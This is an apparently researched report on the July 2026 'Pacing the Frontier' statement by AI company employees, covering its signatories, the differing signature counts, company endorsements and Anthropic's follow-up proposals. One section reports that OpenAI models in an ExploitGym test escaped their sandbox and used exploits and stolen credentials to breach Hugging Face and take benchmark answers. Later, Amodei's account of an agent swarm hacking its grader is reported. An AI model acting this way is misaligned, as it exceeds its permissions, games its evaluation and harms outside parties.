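# Who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026

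## What the statement says and who could sign it

Pacing the Frontier is a short public statement published on 28 July 2026. In it, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Nearly all of them worked at four companies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose main AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; and Meta, which owns Facebook. People in the field call such firms frontier AI companies because their models are among the most capable.

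The statement is under 160 words. Its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has the text, a list of the people who signed, and personal comments from some of them. On the first day, when 1,134 people had signed, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list and comments into a plain-text file, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. This copy is unofficial but useful, because the comments show how signatories interpreted some of the statement's compressed wording.

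### The argument

The signatories begin by granting that AI could make the future "dramatically better" but that nothing guarantees this. They then say that the leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which means having AI systems design, train and test new AI systems. By the summer of 2026, AI systems were already doing part of that work. In June, Anthropic published research arguing that Claude models wrote most of the new code in its codebase (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Fortune). Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude, wrote in his comment that the models take on more of the work every month, including the design and analysis of experiments.

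If AI systems do AI research, each generation helps build a more capable one, possibly faster each time. This process is called recursive self-improvement. The statement does not use the phrase, but The Next Web, in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), identified the process as the signatories' specific fear, and several signatories used the phrase in their comments. The signatories wrote that nobody can predict the exact size of the effect, but they saw "a real risk" of capabilities growing "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

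The statement gives no date. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, commented that many researchers find recursive self-improvement plausible within a few years. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts think an "intelligence explosion", the runaway form of recursive self-improvement, is plausible within two years. Speed matters partly because of misalignment, the risk that a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. Nolan explained that misalignment may become apparent only once the system has more autonomy, and by then a fast-moving company could have assigned it to build the next system.

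So society may need more time. The signatories want it to deal with new risks, put security measures in place and strengthen oversight. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google working on AI oversight, said in his comment that he considers oversight a tractable problem, but that the research needs time to keep up with the models.

A company that slowed down alone would not gain this time. It would lose its place, and its rivals would build the most capable models instead. The signatories describe the same pressure on countries. Critics immediately challenged this part of the argument. The Next Web quoted Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote that the companies "could just stop", and the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Sinofsky is right that any single company could stop, but the others would keep advancing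 the frontier at their own speed. Catalini's question is harder to answer. The signatories recognise the problem by asking for an international effort, but they don't say how anyone would bring China into it.

The last premise is that nobody yet has the tools to pace the whole frontier at once. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast the most advanced AI develops, which can include slowing it. The signatories named no particular tool. According to Nolan, the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance, with a way to verify that a slowdown is happening and a single set of rules that binds every company at the same time. Some experts compare this to nuclear arms control. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, listed antitrust regulations as one obstacle to coordination, since competition law limits what rival companies may agree among themselves. Lauren Deason, an engineer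 at Meta, supported international work on pacing but thought the term itself needed "much more clarity".

Based on these premises, the signatories make one request. They want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say this would build on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models, but don't specify which work. The Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting such models and allowing selective releases, with few rules according to Nolan. Export controls had also stopped access to two Anthropic models for several weeks. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, interprets the reference to existing work as a pitch to the White House, which could treat the request as a continuation of its own policy.

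### An option to slow down

The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and they asked for work on the tools that would make that option real. They did not ask any company to slow down now. A CNN report that ran as ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) misread the statement, opening with the claim that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* described the request correctly, comparing it to having brakes available. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause".

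Some of them do want something close to one, or expect to want it soon. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, commented that he was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe that the pace was dangerous yet. All three could sign because people can want a way to slow down without agreeing on when to use it. Song called deliberate pacing a heavy-handed measure that might never be necessary and that could do more harm than good if governments designed it badly, so she wanted to start the design work before a crisis.

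The verb "pace" helped the statement attract signatures. Many people would not have signed if it had said "stop", in thezvi's judgement, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted blunter language, counted "pace" among its weasel words. Signing did not commit anyone to calling for a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, who had signed, made that call separately in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

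### The Hugging Face breach

In the week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that refused fewer requests than a public model would. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a cache proxy, a server that relays traffic between a network and the outside and stores copies of it. According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's account, they then gained higher privileges, reached a machine with internet access and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the benchmark's solutions. They used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's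 production systems and take the answers. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype.

News reports tied the statement closely to this episode, but in the 70 signatory comments in the first-day copy, only Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, named the breach, calling it an undeniable warning sign. Song cited ExploitGym as evidence of what AI agents can now do, without mentioning what had happened during OpenAI's test. Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote in a separate post, which thezvi reproduced, that "recent events" had shown the need for more work on alignment. One anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the security abilities of frontier models, but still worried about attacks on hospitals and schools. The comments are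 mainly about the race between companies and countries, and the speed of progress in general.

### Who could sign, and how

The organisers opened the statement to employees of frontier AI companies and, judging by the list, interpreted both "employees" and "frontier AI companies" broadly. The four big companies account for 1,116 of the 1,134 entries in the first-day copy. Among the rest are people at Microsoft, Amazon, the French company Mistral and start-ups such as Thinking Machines and Inherent. A researcher from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that hardly counts as a frontier company, also signed. The OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba is listed under the OpenAI Foundation rather than OpenAI, and Ben Buchanan signed as a consultant to Anthropic. Signatories did not have to build models, and the list includes recruiters, an account executive and a content producer.

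Signatories could appear under their own names, usually with a job title, or as "Anonymous" with only their employer shown. On the first day, 867 people signed by name and 267 signed anonymously. Anyone who signed could add a comment, and a handful of the anonymous signatories did. According to a notice on the site, commenters write in a personal capacity and do not necessarily represent their companies' views. The list stayed open after the launch, and thezvi encouraged more lab employees to sign. In early August, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a total of 1,324 signatories.

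How the organisers verified signatories' employers is unknown. CNN, Fortune and The Decoder covered the statement without describing any procedure. Le360, in *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), wrote of 1,273 "verified signatories" on 30 July but gave no method. That article is weak evidence because it lists recommendations that do not appear in the statement.

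An OpenAI employee well known online as "roon" appears on the list under that pseudonym. He wrote that he had signed with his real name and that the people running Pacing the Frontier "decided it's cooler if I'm roon". The organisers therefore knew the name behind at least one pseudonym and edited entries by hand, but this doesn't show whether they confirmed his job or anyone else's. Such checks matter less for named signatories, because colleagues could spot an impostor, but outsiders have only the organisers' word that the anonymous ones are genuine.

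Those organisers included two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards, founded by Steven Adler and Page Hedley, and Encode AI, which campaigns and builds coalitions for AI laws. Encode counts among its successes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires outside audits of frontier AI companies' safety practices. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, credited the two nonprofits with "support", while The Decoder wrote that they "helped organize" the statement. Neither report specifies which of the two recruited signatories, ran the website or handled the text.

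### Signatures and company endorsements

A signature commits the person who signs. Two companies also endorsed the statement in their own names. Anthropic wrote, "We support this petition," and added that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed. It also pointed to its June research on recursive self-improvement, in which it had called for the same kind of tools.

OpenAI was less direct. It said on X that AI development may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. The company hoped to contribute to work on the necessary tools, led by the US government and alongside other labs and the open-source community. OpenAI was agreeing with the petition's request more than praising the petition. The Next Web and thezvi both counted the post as an endorsement, which is reasonable because OpenAI accepted the one thing the signatories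 had asked for.

Senior people at Google and Meta also signed, but neither company did. Meta declined to comment to CNN. Google had not responded when ABC11 carried the report on 29 July. By then, at least 191 Google employees had signed, some with their names hidden.

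## Why reports gave 1,000, 1,134, 1,200 or 1,300 signatures

News reports put the number of signatures anywhere from 1,000 to more than 1,300. Nearly all of these figures were right when reported, because people kept signing after the launch on 28 July. The website displayed a running total, which reporters gave exactly or rounded down.

### One list that kept growing

The lowest figure came from the organisers, who wrote "over 1000 employees" in the *Pacing the Frontier* web page's description, the short text that search engines and social networks display as a preview. They had not changed it by 29 July, when the heading on the same page gave 1,171. Washenko (2026) also put the total at a thousand in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, which Engadget published at 5:20 p.m. New York time on launch day.

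Other reports of the launch used 1,134 or a rounded version of it. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gave 1,134, which is also the number of entries in the first-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*. Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) rounded down. The Next Web used 1,134 in its headline and "more than 1,100" just below it.

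The total passed 1,200 the next day. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* gave 1,224 and said the list had gained 90 names since shortly after the announcement. Subtracting 90 gives 1,134 again, which confirms that he was following the same counter as everyone else. That afternoon Nolan wrote "more than 1,200" in Fortune, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the same phrase on 30 July. By then the list was closer to 1,300. Le360 gave 1,273 that day, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* gave 1,293 as of the morning.

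Willison (2026) quoted 1,324 signatures on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. The latest figure is from 9 September, when Nolan (2026) referred to more than 1,300 signatories in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | Where it appeared | Exact or rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | over 1,000 | Preview text of *Pacing the Frontier*, unchanged on 29 July | Rounded |
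| 28 July, 5:20 p.m. New York time | a thousand | Washenko | Rounded |
| 28 July | more than 1,100 | Allwork.Space | Rounded |
| 28 July | 1,134 | SiliconANGLE, The Next Web, first-day copy | Exact |
| 29 July | 1,171 | Stored copy of *Pacing the Frontier* | Exact |
| 29 July | 1,224 | thezvi | Exact |
| 29 July, 4:52 p.m. New York time | more than 1,200 | Nolan | Rounded |
| 30 July | more than 1,200 | Axios | Rounded |
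| 30 July | 1,273 | Le360 | Exact |
| 30 July, morning | 1,293 | Notebookcheck | Exact |
| 2 August | 1,324 | Willison | Exact |
| 9 September | more than 1,300 | Nolan | Rounded |

The list grew from 1,134 names on the evening of 28 July to 1,324 on 2 August, a gain of 190, or about 17%. It gained 90 names within roughly a day, another 69 by Thursday morning, and only 31 in the three days before Willison's post. The September figure is consistent with a list that had almost stopped growing, since Nolan would presumably have written "more than 1,400" if it had got that far, although she may have reused an older number. Willison's 1,324 appears to be the highest exact total published.

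Some writers attached a later total to the launch date. Notebookcheck's article opens by saying that more than 1,290 employees signed on 28 July, but the list was about 160 names shorter that evening. Willison's wording could be misread the same way, because he wrote that the statement came out on 28 July "featuring" 1,324 signatures.

The first-day copy of the list has nobody from Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever runs, but Willison named him among the signatories five days later. Someone missing from that copy may therefore have signed later.

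### Who employed the 1,134

The first-day copy is still the best basis for a breakdown by company because it shows the whole list at one moment. Of its 1,134 entries, 533 (47%) are from Anthropic, 330 (29%) from OpenAI, 191 (17%) from Google and 62 (5%) from Meta. The other 18 are from elsewhere.

Two of those 18 are included only because of how their entries are worded. Jasjeet Sekhon's employer is listed as "Google DeepMind" instead of "Google", and Shengjia Zhao's as "Meta AI" instead of "Meta", so neither was counted under Google or Meta in the tally by employer. Adding them gives Google 192 signatories and Meta 63. The other 16 are six people at Thinking Machines, three at Inherent, one each at Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, EleutherAI, Imbue and humans&, and Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation.

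The list is less evenly spread across companies than the phrase "employees of competing companies" might suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI together supplied 863 entries, about three quarters of the total, and Anthropic supplied more than Google, Meta and all the smaller organisations combined. Anthropic's staff were signing something close to their employer's published position, but the statement would still have had 601 signatures without them.

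Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for the later totals, but Anthropic's share of the 1,324 must be between 40% and 55%, depending on how many of the 190 people who signed between 28 July and 2 August worked there. Even if all 190 worked at OpenAI, OpenAI would have reached only 520, still behind Anthropic's 533.

The headline total counts every entry equally, including the 267 anonymous signatories, who made up just under a quarter of the list. The other 867 count as named because they are listed as something other than "Anonymous". They include the pseudonymous roon and several people who gave a single name, such as Shu and Winston at Anthropic and Jun and Moye at Google, so an outsider could identify slightly fewer than 867 people.

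### Were they all employees of frontier AI companies?

Nearly all the signatories were "employees of frontier AI companies", as the heading on the website described them, but a few either were not employees or did not work at a frontier AI company. SiliconANGLE was therefore slightly wrong to write that all 1,134 worked at companies building frontier models.

Ben Buchanan is at a frontier company but signed as a consultant. A strict count would exclude him because a consultant usually isn't on a company's staff. But the signatures are interesting because they come from people inside these companies, and a consultant may see much of what happens there, so a looser count would include him.

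Zaremba works for a nonprofit foundation that has its own staff and purposes and doesn't train models, so "employee of a frontier AI company" is technically wrong. But he is the foundation's head of AI resilience, and the foundation is tied to OpenAI, which he cofounded, so calling him an outsider would be odd.

Gonçalo Paulo, an interpretability researcher at EleutherAI, is the weakest fit. His field, the study of what happens inside AI models, is relevant to the statement. But if he qualifies, so would researchers at many other nonprofits and universities, and the organisers evidently did not mean to include them all.

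The start-ups Thinking Machines, Inherent, Imbue and humans& are AI companies, as is Mistral, but whether each works at the frontier depends on how one defines it. Microsoft and Amazon are very large companies with their own AI models, but neither is among the four companies that dominate the list.

These judgements change the count very little. The strictest possible reading, which counts only people employed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, would remove the 16 people elsewhere and Buchanan, leaving 1,117 of the 1,134. The Next Web's "more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta" is correct even on that reading. Notebookcheck's claim of more than 1,290 employees at those four companies is almost certainly wrong, since it would leave room for at most two signatories from anywhere else.

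The list records where people worked when they signed, so reports that call all the signatories employees become less accurate as people leave. Jacob Coxon appears in the first-day copy as an Anthropic employee. In September he resigned publicly, accusing the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan's article about his departure gives the total as more than 1,300 employees, though at least one of them, Coxon, was no longer an employee by then.

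### What share of each company signed

On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask, who founded the privacy technology nonprofit OpenMined, estimated the share of employees who had signed at several companies. He divided the number of signatories from each company by its employee count on LinkedIn that day. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind, or about 4% across all three. He did not give a rate for Meta. thezvi reproduced his figures.

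The table below compares his rates with two other sets that use the same LinkedIn headcounts. One uses the signatory counts from the first-day copy. The other gives upper limits for 2 August, calculated for each employer as if all 190 later signatories worked there.

| Company | Trask's count | LinkedIn headcount | Trask's rate | Rate from first-day copy | Ceiling on 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
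| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Google/DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 4.7% |

Trask's numerators come from a text search of the web page, which counts mentions of a company rather than people. He must have expanded the list first, because the page initially shows only 20 signatories. Searching the expanded list could overcount, because the page repeats the employer's name under each personal comment, and some comments also mention companies. Jason Wolfe's, for example, begins with "OpenAI". A few entries also contain a company's name twice, such as that of Marina Favaro, who works at "The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic".

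His counts for the three companies total 41 more than the first-day copy lists for them. Some of the extra hits may be new signatures, since the list was growing that evening, but probably not all of them, because the whole list had gained only 37 names by the time it reached 1,171. Using the first-day copy's numbers instead changes no rate by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

The denominators are a bigger worry. LinkedIn counts people whose profiles name a company as their employer. This can inflate the count by including contractors and former staff who never updated their profiles, but it also misses employees without a profile. The size of these errors may differ between companies. The LinkedIn figures are therefore too imprecise to show that OpenAI now has more employees than DeepMind, which thezvi inferred from a gap of about 250 people in 10,000.

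The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI still holds. OpenAI's rate would match Anthropic's only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the number LinkedIn showed. An error that large in one company's headcount, without a similar one in the other's, is hard to believe.

Google's rate is much less reliable, because the numerator and denominator cover different groups. The headcount of 10,219 appears to be DeepMind's alone, which is how thezvi read it. But the search for "Google" counted signatories from across the parent company, including Toby Scales, a security executive at Google Cloud, and dozens of software engineers whose entries name no division. Well-known DeepMind researchers such as Neel Nanda are also listed simply under "Google", so nobody can use the list to separate the two groups. DeepMind's true rate on that evening was probably below 1.9%. For Google as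 a whole, which employs well over 100,000 people, it was below 0.2%. Meta's rate has the same problem, with 63 signatories in a company of tens of thousands, most of whom don't work on frontier models.

Even an exact count of signatories would not settle whom to include in the denominator when calculating the share who signed. Measuring support among AI researchers requires dividing by the number of researchers, which none of these companies' LinkedIn totals provide. The signatories also include account executives and recruiters, who would have to be removed from the numerator, but many entries list no job title.

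### What a total says about opinion inside a company

The total is a minimum count of supporters, whatever the employees who didn't sign thought. If the entries are genuine, at least 533 people at Anthropic and at least 330 at OpenAI supported the request strongly enough to sign it on or before the first day. Those are large numbers of people to agree publicly on a question that affects their employers' core business.

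The total does not show what colleagues who didn't sign thought. They may have opposed the statement, found it too weak, worried about their careers, or never heard of it. The organisers have not said whom they approached, and they probably collected most of the signatures before the launch. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg was the first to report that the letter was circulating, and the list already had about a thousand names when the first news reports appeared. If the organisers worked through personal contacts, large parts of each company may have had no chance to sign until the statement was public. The fact that nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by that evening is therefore not evidence that nine in ten disagreed with it.

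The list can't support a claim of consensus. Nanda wrote, in a post that thezvi quoted, that he was glad "this is consensus across labs". He may be right, but only about 4% of the staff signed, and the list could look the same whether or not most of the others agreed. A letter can show majority support if enough employees sign it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return. For Pacing the Frontier, only an anonymous survey of a random sample of employees would give comparable information.

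Comparisons between companies are also complicated because signing was easier for some employees than for others. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and the company backed the statement. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day his chief scientist signed. An employee with the same views might well sign at Anthropic and stay quiet at Meta. But a company's attitude can't explain all of the difference, because OpenAI also endorsed the request and had only a third of Anthropic's participation rate. Differences in opinion, in recruitment by the organisers and in the mix of jobs could account for the rest.

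The signatures also don't all represent the same degree of support. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he feared that big companies would capture the regulators and that governments would misuse the technology. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he thought anyone who was going to attempt it should plan it first. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was unsure whether automated AI research was the right thing for the government to focus on. Each of them counts the same in the total as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who considers a coordinated slowdown necessary for survival. thezvi concluded from the letter that many lab employees are "terrified", which describes Gao much better than Krisciunas.

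A participation rate for a whole company hides differences between ranks. thezvi noticed that far more than 4% of the most prominent people had signed, and guessed that the organisers had concentrated on them. That would make sense, since famous names attract reporters and further signatures. But senior staff may also be more worried. Samuel Marks, who signed the statement and leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in September that among AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Either explanation would put an unusual number of executives and chief scientists near the top of the list, so the signatures alone can't show which mattered more.

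## Anthropic's signatories, led by Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and four of his co-founders signed the statement on its first day. Nearly half of the first-day signatures came from Anthropic, and none of the other three big companies had as much of its leadership on the list. Anthropic had already asked for much the same thing in June.

### Who signed

Four other co-founders appear with Amodei in the first-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, namely Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. Kaplan, a physicist, is chief science officer. He is best known for showing in 2020, with colleagues at OpenAI, that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power. Clark, a former journalist, is head of public benefit. Olah leads interpretability research. Mann, an engineer who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, is listed only as a co-founder.

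Some of the signatories below them run the work the statement is about. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Boris Cherny is head of Claude Code, the programming agent that Anthropic's own engineers use. Jan Leike jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI until he resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products. He then joined Anthropic to continue that research.

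Job titles on the list are a poor guide to rank at Anthropic, because the company calls a large part of its staff "Member of Technical Staff". Joseph signed under that title, as did Mike Krieger, the co-founder of Instagram and a former chief product officer of Anthropic. Leike gave no title. Searching for words like "head" or "lead" to count Anthropic's senior signatories would miss all three.

The named entries do not include co-founders Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish or Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and Dario's sister. They may have signed later or anonymously, though a co-founder would have little apparent reason to sign anonymously when the chief executive had signed by name. Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement, since the company endorsed the statement.

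Amodei seems to have been the only chief executive to sign from the four companies that supplied nearly all the signatures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta are not among the first-day names. Notebookcheck and Willison both picked out famous people from the longer list without mentioning any of them, and would very likely have mentioned Altman or Zuckerberg if either had been there. At least two chief executives of other companies signed. Tantum Collins, who runs the start-up Inherent, is in the first-day copy, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence had joined by about 30 July, when Notebookcheck named him as a signatory.

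None of the five co-founders added a comment on the first day, so evidence of their reasons has to come from what they published before and afterwards.

### The June research

Since at least the spring, Clark had been talking about AI systems that build their successors. In May he estimated a more than 60% chance that a model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 4 June he and Marina Favaro, a colleague who also signed the statement, published the evidence behind this worry in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

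Favaro and Clark's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Engineers were also merging about eight times as much code per person per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warned that lines of code measure quantity, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that the company's best model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Favaro and Clark thought the real gain was somewhat lower.

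Writing code is only part of AI research, so they also looked at experiments. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

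Models did less well at deciding what to try next. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. In another 127 moments, when the human's choice had been good, the models won only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that the models may be useful to researchers but can't yet run a research programme by themselves.

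All of this evidence came from inside Anthropic, and Claude was the judge in some of it. It strongly supports the claim that AI systems now do much of the work of AI research, but only much more weakly the claim that they will soon direct it. Favaro and Clark themselves wrote that full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable.

Joseph's comment on the statement is useful because he sees the work that matters most, the training of the base models, while much of the June paper is about code across the whole company. He wrote that Claude's growing share of the work on that training had "significantly increased our rate of progress". He works for the same company, so he isn't an independent check on its figures, but he didn't exaggerate. He was unsure "if or where it tops out", and concluded only that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous and that being able to slow down would be prudent.

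Favaro and Clark also argued in the June paper that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development down, or to halt it for a while. They expected Anthropic to take part in a slowdown if there were a reliable way to verify it and the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Axios called this the first explicit call by a frontier lab for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

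That condition is hard to meet. Well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same circumstances, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that cheated could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible in principle, but added that such arrangements took decades to build.

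The statement of 28 July asked the US government to help create these missing tools, so Anthropic had little reason not to endorse it. Mowshowitz reproduced the endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In it, the company said it was glad to see "broad agreement across the field". Neither the endorsement nor the statement repeats the June promise to slow down if others do, so anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to that promise has to cite the earlier paper.

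### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, the same week the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which, by his account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned, more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

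He had not supported earlier calls for a pause. When thousands of people signed a letter asking for one in 2023, he thought researchers would have nothing useful to do with the time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models misbehaved in ways that researchers could investigate, so he believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument for slowing down than fear alone, because it gives a reason why extra time is more useful now than in 2023. It also means that the benefit of a slowdown depends on the safety research that companies do during it.

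His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
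3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators' access is permanent and that they can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei conceded that the company's own risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, have an obvious weakness: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

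Outside evaluators can make a later agreement to slow down believable, since no company will trust a rival's promise if nobody can check it, but they don't slow anything down by themselves. Altman said OpenAI would also let evaluators in. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Elon Musk and Hassabis supported the plan, though Hassabis thought parts of it needed more work. China's foreign ministry called the plan fearmongering, which is a bad sign for the third step.

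Anthropic followed up later in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposing that the public track how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. It published its own figures for all three and planned to have the evaluators monitor them.

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the first evaluators had started work by November. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. It would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and would provide for pacing the frontier more broadly. He wanted federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Zvi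 Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

### Why Anthropic did not slow down alone

Anthropic kept producing new models while its leaders made these arguments. It was already offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when they signed the statement, and by mid-September it had Claude Mythos 5.1. Two days after Amodei's first essay, White reported that the company had decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. Embedded evaluators may learn more than a government institute could from testing a finished model, but Anthropic selects them and has no say in who works at the institute, so neither kind of scrutiny replaces the other.

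Anthropic has not slowed down alone because it believes doing so would achieve little. In June, it wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but this would only change which company was in front. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone could be less safe. Amodei also does not want authoritarian governments to build the most powerful AI first.

Amodei also believes that a leading company can improve the behaviour of the others, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field, and concedes in a footnote that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

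Mowshowitz used these admissions to argue that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has less reason to stay in first, and that by racing it pushes its rivals to race as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company asking for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to go public.

Anthropic's argument is convincing against stopping completely while everyone else carries on, but less so against a modest delay. A leading company can give up some of its lead without falling behind, and Amodei says Anthropic has done this several times. OpenAI and Google could each give the same reason for continuing, and this is the deadlock the signatories wanted the government to help break.

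Amodei's position on pausing is also hard to reconcile with the June paper. Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause if the others verifiably did too. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and said he had long thought so. He may have meant only an open-ended halt, since he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. But anyone negotiating with the company would want to know whether the June offer still included a pause.

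### Kaplan on how to measure the pace

Companies can't agree on a limit without agreeing on what to measure. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow signatory, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures, offered to work on them and explained why he thought perplexity was not enough.

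Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. It comes from the pretraining loss, which is the average surprise at each token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

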